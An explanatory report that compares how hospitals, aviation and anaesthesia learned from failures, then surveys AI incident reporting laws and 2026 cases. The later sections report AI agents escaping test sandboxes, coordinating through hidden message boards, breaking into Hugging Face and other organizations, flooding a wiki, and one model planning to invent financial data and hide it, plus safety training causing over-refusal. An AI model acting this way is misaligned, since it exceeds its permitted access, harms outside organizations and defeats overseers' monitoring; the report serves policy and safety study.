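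Nobody measured how many patients either change saved, and the injuries are probably too rare for anyone to do so. The successes are also few compared with the number of reports. England's system had received millions by 2008, though it would be unfair to count a report of a minor fall as a failure just because it didn't lead to a national alert.

The other argument for reporting is that it changes attitudes: staff who report a hazard and see it fixed will speak up again. Allen Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that staff at English hospitals with higher reporting rates had a better opinion of their hospital's reporting culture. The study could not show which came first, and reporting rates had no clear relation to hospitals' death rates. Conversely, Graban suggests that when hospitals investigate few reports and act on fewer, staff learn that filing one is not worth the effort. The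 American audits fit that explanation, although nobody asked the staff directly.

Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) conducted the widest review of outcomes, covering 43 studies of incident reporting systems. They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change particular procedures or settings, but little evidence that patients did better afterwards or that reporting changed how managers and staff thought about safety.

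This verdict is weaker than it sounds because reporting is unusually hard to test. Hospitals adopted it almost everywhere at once, so there are few without it to compare. Counts of reports can't show whether it works either. A proper test would need independent record reviews from before and after adoption, in hospitals with and without a reporting system, on a larger scale than the reviews in North Carolina and the Netherlands.

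## Why hospitals learned less from incidents than aviation and anaesthesia did

Almost all hospitals now have incident reporting, so the best available comparison is with other fields. The reformers of 1999 admired aviation and anaesthesia, which seemed to have learned from their failures much faster than hospitals had. This is broadly true of aviation, but the evidence for anaesthesia is weaker than its reputation suggests. Neither field relied mainly on the kind of reporting system that hospitals built.

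### How US aviation learns

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension. NASA's analysts read every report, about 100,000 a year, remove the names and alert the FAA to hazards. They also warn researchers not to use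 the reports to estimate how often anything happens, because pilots choose what to send and the reports are therefore incomplete, as hospitals' reports are.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and is independent of the airlines and the FAA. Its investigators have the wreckage and the flight recorders, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a damages suit. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which binds every operator of that type of aircraft. When a hospital discovers that its morphine pump accepts ten times the right dose, it can put a limit on its own pumps, but other hospitals may go on using the same pump without one.

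The FAA does not always choose a strong fix. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond if the plane's software pushed the nose down. Like retraining a nurse after an error, this relied on people to respond correctly. The FAA grounded the planes and required new software only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after the first, bringing the total deaths to 346.

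Between February 2009 and January 2025 no American airliner had a major fatal crash, although accidents in 2018 and 2019 each killed one passenger. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in the late 1990s to study groups of accidents and agree on fixes, may deserve part of the credit. The team said that it had cut the risk of dying on a US airliner by 83 percent within about ten years. That figure compares the risk before and after, and aircraft were improving anyway, so the team's work may not explain the whole drop.

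### How firm is the anaesthesia record?

In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues interviewed anaesthesia staff about mistakes they had made or seen. They collected 359 preventable incidents, such as breathing tubes coming loose and staff mixing up syringes. Human error was the main factor in 82 percent of them, and the equipment often made the error easy to make.

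Anaesthetists also had a financial reason to act. In the early 1980s they were about 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for about 11 percent of the money insurers paid out for injuries. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began sending members to read insurers' closed malpractice files. Robert Caplan and colleagues reported in 1990 on 1,541 claims, of which 522 involved a breathing problem. About three quarters of those resulted from too little ventilation, a tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, or difficulty inserting a tube. Most of these patients had died or suffered brain damage, and the reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72 percent of the injuries.

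That 72 percent should be discounted somewhat. In a later experiment, Caplan's group gave anaesthetists descriptions of cases that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

Anaesthesia's remedies suited the problem. Harvard's hospitals introduced monitoring standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists followed in 1986. By the early 1990s American anaesthetists routinely measured blood oxygen with a finger clip and checked for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath to confirm that the breathing tube was in the windpipe. Manufacturers fitted machines with connectors that accept only the right gas and controls that keep the oxygen from falling too low, and these features work even when the anaesthetist is tired.

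*To Err Is Human* cited anaesthesia as proof that medicine could become safe. It said that deaths had fallen at least 40-fold, from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to one per 200,000 or 300,000. Other estimates are less impressive.

| Estimate | Patients | Deaths blamed on anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Beecher and Todd, 1954 | Ten US university hospitals, 1948–1952 | 1 in 1,560 |
| *To Err Is Human* | US, early 1980s | 1 in 5,000 |
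| *To Err Is Human* | US, 1990s | 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Lagasse, 2002 | Two US university hospital networks, 1990s | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Li and colleagues, 2009 | US death certificates, 1999–2005 | about 1 in 122,000 surgical stays |
| Bainbridge and colleagues, 2012 | Pooled studies from many countries, 1990s–2000s | about 1 in 29,000 |

Estimates of deaths from anaesthesia over roughly the same period differ about 20-fold, mostly because researchers disagree about when to attribute a death to anaesthesia. Robert Lagasse counted deaths to which an anaesthetist's error had contributed, while estimates from death certificates rely only on what a doctor chose to write.

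The best evidence on the trend comes from studies pooled by Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues. In those studies, deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 after that. More than 90 percent of the fall had happened by the 1970s and 1980s, and most of that period came before the monitoring standards.

Harvard's figures aren't enough to show that its monitoring standards worked either. John Eichhorn counted 10 major accidents among about 757,000 healthy patients before July 1985 and one among 244,000 afterwards. If the risk had stayed the same, a split at least that favourable would have happened by chance about one time in five. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen. Staff noticed low oxygen 19 times as often with it, but complications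 after surgery were about equally common in both groups. Deaths from anaesthesia were too rare for even that trial to detect a difference.

Anaesthesia almost certainly became much safer. Better drugs and training probably account for a good part of the improvement, and it is uncertain how much came from studying incidents.

### Testing the usual explanations

If a healthy patient stops breathing and dies under anaesthesia during a hernia repair, the hernia is obviously not the cause. On a ward, an injury caused by care often looks like part of the patient's illness. The federal audits make this the best-supported explanation for hospitals' slower progress, but it explains why reporting failed better than it explains why the harm continued. Central-line infections fell even though a single infection rarely shows what went wrong.

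Hospitals also learned less because their work is more complex. Three mechanisms accounted for most claims against anaesthetists over breathing problems, while drug injuries on a general ward involve hundreds of drugs. Yoel Donchin and colleagues observed an Israeli intensive care unit in the early 1990s and estimated that staff performed 178 actions a day on each patient. They got about 99 percent of these right, which left 1.7 errors per patient per day. But complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because England's "never events" are a short list of simple mistakes and they have not clearly declined.

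The lack of anyone who can order a change only partly explains why hospitals learned less. American regulators can order changes to equipment, and in 2010 the Food and Drug Administration ordered the manufacturer Baxter to recall and destroy as many as 200,000 infusion pumps. Nobody has similar power over how wards use their pumps, and Ontario's compulsory surgical checklist is a discouraging precedent for creating it. Orders seem to work when the fix is an object, such as a weaker vial of midazolam, because an inspector can see whether it is there. Most airworthiness directives concern objects. The conversation that a surgical checklist requires is much harder to enforce.

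Payment is a popular explanation. Sunil Eappen and colleagues found that a chain of 12 American hospitals earned about $39,000 more, before fixed costs, from a privately insured surgical patient who had a complication than from one who did not. Medicare removed a small part of this bad incentive in 2008, with no visible effect on infections. Anaesthetists paid for injuries directly through their own insurance premiums and could change their own practice, whereas a hospital's finance director cannot stop a surgeon from skipping a step.

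René Amalberti, Berwick and two colleagues argued in 2005 that very safe industries limit the discretion of their experts. Passengers don't ask which pilot is flying, because any qualified pilot will fly the same way, and anaesthetists have moved towards working like this. The Keystone project fits the argument, since its nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. But limits on discretion can go too far, as with drug warnings, which doctors are often right to override.

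The weakest explanation for hospitals' slow progress is that their patients became sicker. Sicker patients can hide an improvement in the crude rate of harm, but Bainbridge and colleagues found that deaths among surgical patients fell over the same decades that their underlying risk rose.

### Why so many recoverable failures taught so little

Hospital failures are frequent and mostly survivable, so hospitals should have had more to learn from than any airline. One difficulty is that the failures were frequent only in total across all hospitals. Even 98,000 deaths a year, spread over roughly 6,000 hospitals, comes to about one every three weeks at an average hospital. Those deaths would occur on different wards, from different causes, and mostly among people already ill. Any one nurse might see a particular failure once in several years.

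Recovering from a failure also removes the reason to fix its cause. The researchers Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with missing supplies, broken equipment and wrong information. More than nine times in ten, the nurse solved the immediate problem and did nothing to stop it from happening again. If there was no clean linen, she took some from the next ward, which then ran short. Her patient needed a bed, so this was good nursing, but the managers who could have fixed the supply never found out that it had failed. Likewise, once the naloxone works and somebody resets the pump, the woman's morphine overdose leaves no sign that anything needs fixing.

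Staff also get used to working around safety devices. In a 2008 study, Koppel and his colleagues looked at nurses who were supposed to scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. They found 15 kinds of workaround, such as keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside, and 31 causes, including crumpled labels and dead batteries. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for about 10 percent of drugs. Most overrides probably hurt nobody, which made further overrides seem more reasonable.

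The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of NASA's loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after several flights, but because every shuttle had returned safely, they gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

Aviation has neutral reporting, expert investigators and a powerful regulator, but it too has failed to learn from a frequent failure that usually ended well. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB went back through existing data. It found 15,214 occasions near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The information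 had been there for years, but helicopters kept using the route.

Frequent failures helped hospitals learn when somebody counted them. A Michigan intensive care unit could see within a few months whether its infection rate had fallen, while crashes are too rare for an airline to learn anything from its crash rate that quickly. Hospitals had enough incidents to compare rates, but they mostly investigated cases one at a time, a method that suits rare disasters with plenty of physical evidence.

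### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing hospitals with aviation is unfair in some ways. An airline can cancel a flight in a storm, but a hospital can't refuse a patient because she is too ill. Pilots usually die in the crashes that kill their passengers, so they share the risk in a way that clinicians don't. Aviation has also kept the same definition of harm while medicine has widened its own. Aviation's count of deaths is complete because crashes are obvious, whereas a death caused by medical care can be mistaken for a death from illness. With an equally good count, hospitals might show more improvement than they do.

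Anaesthesia avoids some of these objections because it takes place in the same hospitals, with many of the same patients. But it is one specialty dealing with a few dangers over a few hours, so it is more natural to compare it with a single type of hospital harm, such as central-line infections. Those have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1999, while deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell by about a third between Bainbridge's last two periods. The claim that hospitals learned less therefore holds for hospital harm as a whole, but not for every type of harm.

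The experts convened by the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, were also more positive than the record reviews. The foundation's *Free from Harm* (2015) says that most of them thought care had become safer, but that progress had been much slower than anticipated. Berwick and Shojania led the panel, which blamed a "project-by-project approach" for the lack of wider change and wanted hospitals to manage safety as one system. This explanation fits the evidence poorly, because the harms that fell furthest were mostly ones that hospitals had tackled one at a time. The panel's complaint that hospitals compete on safety, and so keep useful information from each other, is more convincing. A network of children's hospitals that shared its data had seen significant improvements, although hospitals that volunteer to share may differ from the rest.

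### A national safety board

The panel also wanted central oversight of patient safety, and others have since proposed something closer to the NTSB. In September 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) sent President Biden *A Transformational Effort on Patient Safety*, which called progress "spotty and local". It recommended a White House coordinator, a federal list of high-priority harms with public reporting on them, and an independent National Patient Safety Team modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The group that prepared the report included Berwick, Pronovost and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. Joe Kiani, one of the group's two leaders, was then head of Masimo, a company that sells patient monitors, so he had something to gain from a safety drive.

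The team PCAST proposed would study hazards, protect the people who gave it information and publish advice that hospitals could ignore. PCAST suggested only that hospital accreditors consider using the advice. The team would be something like the NTSB, but with no equivalent of the FAA to act on its findings. Relias Media's *President's Group on Patient Safety Publishes Recommendations* quotes a critic, Norwood, who expected little effect because the report did not deal with malpractice liability, which discourages doctors from admitting errors.

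*Barragán Introduces the National Patient Safety Board Act* (2022), from Rep. Nanette Barragán's office, described a parallel proposal in Congress for a new independent federal agency. The office's 2024 release, *Reps. Barragán and Burgess Introduce National Patient Safety Board Act*, placed the board inside the health department. The board would identify widespread harms and study their causes and early warning signs, without investigating every incident or requiring hospitals to submit more data. Studying common harms in groups is a sensible lesson from the hospital record, but relying on existing data is riskier because hospitals' own systems miss so much harm.

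The 2024 bill had sponsors from both parties, and the anaesthetists' society endorsed it (ASA, 2024). It got no further than a House subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024), and lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Biden administration held a White House forum on safety in September 2024, and Medicare adopted a measure that asks hospitals to attest to their safety practices, as Patients for Patient Safety US reported. The Jewish Healthcare Foundation in Pittsburgh was one of the board's main backers. After the White House and Congress failed to create a board, the foundation asked what such a board would do and gathered experts to do it, according to its *Listening Sessions Strengthen CASH's Vision of a Safety-Focused Ambition Health System*. The result is a 2026 white paper describing an imaginary health system designed around safety, which real health systems can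 choose to copy.

The federal government has cut back AHRQ, which funds most patient safety research. Its staff fell from roughly 300 in early 2025 to 74, according to AJMC (2026). Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, found that the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants out of the $345 million Congress gave it for fiscal year 2026, and had issued no new grant in over a year.

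In July 2026 AHRQ told researchers that it was ending many existing grants to "better prioritize agency resources". Patient safety was first on its list of priorities (Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies*, 2026), but one of the cancelled projects was a randomized trial of antibiotic use across 40 hospitals. A health department spokesperson said the agency had not terminated the grants, only declined to continue them. By September more than 150 grants were affected, and both of Pennsylvania's senators, a Democrat and a Republican, had asked for an explanation (WPSU's *McCormick, Fetterman question termination of more than 150 health research grants*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since concluded that the health department broke the law in 2025 by withholding $78 million meant for the agency's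 research (Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*).

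## How AI incidents are reported and investigated now

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. Public databases collect news stories about AI failures, and new laws require companies to report some incidents to a government office. These laws deal mostly with harm that has already happened. But in the incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, got into systems they had no permission to use and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody.

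### Databases built from the news

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections of AI incidents, and modelled it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors accept any plausible claim that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports the database held in March 2025. A handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and the most active were current or former editors. The number of entries therefore depends on what journalists cover and how much time a few editors have, so it is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

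The entries also do little to help engineers avoid the same failures, because news stories rarely explain what went wrong inside the system. The editors began asking companies for their own accounts, but only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then include one. Richards and colleagues accept that the database falls short of its original purpose and think it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure. For example, they found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organization rather than an individual user.

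Public reports can support a thorough analysis of an incident if official investigators have already examined it. In 2022 Carl Macrae, who had criticized health care for collecting reports without investigating them, identified 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. He could do this because regulators had published detailed investigations of the crash. Most AI incidents have no similar published investigations.

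The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news and uses AI to classify them. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), explains at some length why the event counts as an incident, but the only cause it gives is that the model misread its instructions and permissions.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to go further: a log of what the agent did, details of how the company built and configured it, and information about the tools it used. The log should include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Companies seldom publish such records, which may contain private or commercially sensitive information. Even with the records, the cause can be uncertain.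 After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, might together have caused it.

Companies' automatic checks miss some failures too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

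### What the laws count as an incident

Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of morphine and a nurse notices before giving it. The AI Incident Database would accept this near miss, but none of the new AI laws would require anyone to report it. If the patient died and the system counted as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act would give the system's maker ten days to report the death. California's law would probably not apply, because it is about catastrophes and loss of control.

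| Rules | Reportable events | Events without harm | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Security breaches only | 5 days for a breach, 15 for harm |
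| California, SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | Deception only | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | Deception only | 72 hours |

The duty in the first row does not yet apply in practice. It falls on makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

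The EU sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies can meet them by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code, and that reports under it go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

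California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The two time limits in the table come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way such a risk can arise.

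The law requires developers to report only one kind of event that has hurt nobody, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version would have covered only events linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

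Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They also point out that nobody has settled what counts as a single incident. If the same model gives a thousand people the same dangerous advice, a database could record one incident or a thousand.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began as a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and gave them hacking problems in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out and, between July 9 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

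Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found the connection on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and disclosed it the next day.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. May 12: during a training run, an agent used shared company software to leave a note for other agents, although the agents were meant to work separately.
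2. Late May: an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next event did not know how much the agents were communicating.
3. July 4: heavy use by the agents crashed the shared software.
4. July 5: the security team opened an incident, closed one known weakness and later rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed.
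5. July 8: the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

The security team repaired what had broken, but nobody yet understood that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators inferred from the traces on their own servers that the agent was looking for stored answers to the test. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning and found that most of them already had the answer. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a solver had reached the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the extra hacking could not have raised their scores. The agents were also stuck on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198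 of the 898 problems in the set, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate investigation on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. According to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026), METR counted 1,200 agents, some of which went on to attack Hugging Face.

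OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That conclusion is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. But the software was not running on these tests, so the missing coverage was a bigger problem than any flaw in the monitors.

Even so, SB 53 did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet the law's threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody had died or suffered injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable. KQED's summary leaves out the law's deception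 category, which does not require harm and excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not escape. A stronger reason for not requiring a report is that the agents got around OpenAI's controls mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is not clearly deception.

State senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill that would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

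The EU code fits the attack better, since its five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. There is some doubt that it applies too, because the AI Act governs models placed on the EU market and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, also took part.

### How the other cases came to light

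The second case became public because outsiders found it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages and published their report on September 4. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Company officials had known for weeks, but OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly.

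| Case | When it happened | Who made it public | Who investigated | Report due in California? | Report due under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Both companies, METR and Redwood, several states | No | Probably |
| OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with posts | Spring | Outside researchers, September 4 | The researchers | No | No clear category |
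| OpenAI agents put files from a test online | April | OpenAI, September 16 | OpenAI | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic models broke into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | Anthropic | Probably not | Possibly |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | September 20 | OpenAI, by September 25 | OpenAI, California | Probably not | Probably not |

The last two columns are interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings, except for California's decision on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that the Anthropic breaches also happened during tests. Three break-ins at real organizations come closest to the EU code's category for breaches, but the AI Office would have to judge from the details whether they were serious enough.

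The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. In July, KQED pointed out that a company that had disclosed no incidents might still have had some, because no law required it to tell the public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged many more cases at OpenAI. The state's complaint cites incidents involving the RubyGems software library, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which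 it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80.

If those figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. That share is not comparable with the hospital audits' capture rates, because OpenAI already knew about all 80. The incidents also varied widely in severity, not all were successful attacks, and no court has tested the count.

### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

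After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for the models it was preparing to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required monitoring of agents' reasoning in training runs and tests where its more capable models can use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

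The September 20 case was an early test of the new controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection was much better than in May, when warning signs went unheeded for weeks, but the response was still slow. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

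On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Employees can flag an event, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an event need not cause harm to qualify, so the framework covers near misses that the laws leave out. In one of the first six reports, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI cautioned that the six cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

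State officials opened their own inquiries. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena in August, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General) describes 15 states pressing the company for information. California began investigating in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Attorney General Bonta's claim that the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

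The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the much older claim of public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and changes to how OpenAI tests its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found. That is partly true, since Anthropic's models broke into three organizations. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that several breakouts became public only after independent researchers found them.

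OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also says that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the report's contributors have since joined OpenAI and Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

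Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has filed a report under SB 53 or the EU code. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack, but did not say whether this included a formal report. SB 53 reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an annual summary with companies' details removed, starting in 2027.

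## What the hospital record predicts for AI incident reporting

The new reporting rules for AI repeat much of what hospitals tried after 1999, so the hospital record is a reasonable source of predictions. It covers only one industry, and AI differs from hospitals in ways that could make the results better or worse. The table lists six predictions, each with the hospital finding behind it and a result that would count against it.

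| Prediction for AI | Hospital finding | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents will go unreported, especially where definitions are narrow | Hospitals missed 86 percent of the harms that reviewers found in the 2012 federal audit and about half in the 2025 one, often because staff did not think of them as harms | Independent reviewers search a company's logs and find that it had already reported most of the serious failures |
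| Reports will pile up faster than anyone analyses them | Staff in England file about three million reports a year, and few get a thorough investigation | Regulators publish a cause for most reports, without growing delays |
| Many fixes will be weak | Only 8 percent of the recommendations in Victoria's root cause analyses were strong | A similar tally for AI finds that most fixes make the failure impossible or much harder |
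| People will dispute the trends | Experts disagreed about the 2010s even though they could divide harms by admissions | Separate teams with separate data on harm and use agree on the direction |
| Some safeguards will cause new failures | Deaths among transferred children rose in Pittsburgh after the hospital introduced computerized ordering | Broad checks after each new safeguard find no new kinds of harm |
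| Gains will slip under pressure | Central-line infections lost five years of improvement within months in 2020 | A measured harm stays low through a rushed release or a staff cut |

### The AI record so far

Nobody has audited an AI company the way the Inspector General audited hospitals. The closest equivalent is California's complaint against OpenAI. If the complaint's untested figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of OpenAI's incidents.

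Reporting rates can be high when incidents are hard to miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, cites a study estimating that US reporting systems received reports of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Like those collisions, the patient falls that hospital staff reported every time in the 2012 audit were hard to miss. An AI agent that deletes a company's database is similarly obvious. A chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong dose is more like the harms that nurses took for side effects, and most such cases will probably go unreported. Requiring reports by law may not help much with these cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance is low even where the law requires reports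 of bad reactions to vaccines.

If few incidents meet the legal definitions, government offices may never face a backlog. One is more likely to build up inside companies, where monitoring software raises alerts and, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, people must check which are real. Public databases already contain incidents with no explanation. The AI Incident Database's editors planned to have experts label each incident with a possible technical cause, but Richards and colleagues found no such labels in March 2025. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to known incidents, which would save editors time but not find causes.

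Analyzing reports also costs money. The US government estimates that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024.

Nobody has tallied AI fixes by strength either. One common fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Ezell and colleagues describe a line Anthropic added in 2024 telling Claude not to call news from after its training "unverified" or a rumour. This resembles retraining a nurse, since it works only if the model follows the instruction. It is probably somewhat stronger, because the model receives the instruction every time and a nurse may forget the course. Taking away a tool or password the agent does not need would be the equivalent of a pump that blocks the dose.

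The easiest prediction to confirm is that safeguards will cause new failures. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which training models to refuse harmful requests also made them refuse harmless ones, and in which edits to a model's stored knowledge lowered its scores on other tests. Nobody knows how often such failures happen.

Hardly any evidence supports or contradicts the prediction that gains will slip, because no AI harm has a reliable count going back several years. Testing the prediction would require a count long enough to show a harm falling and then either staying down or rising again.

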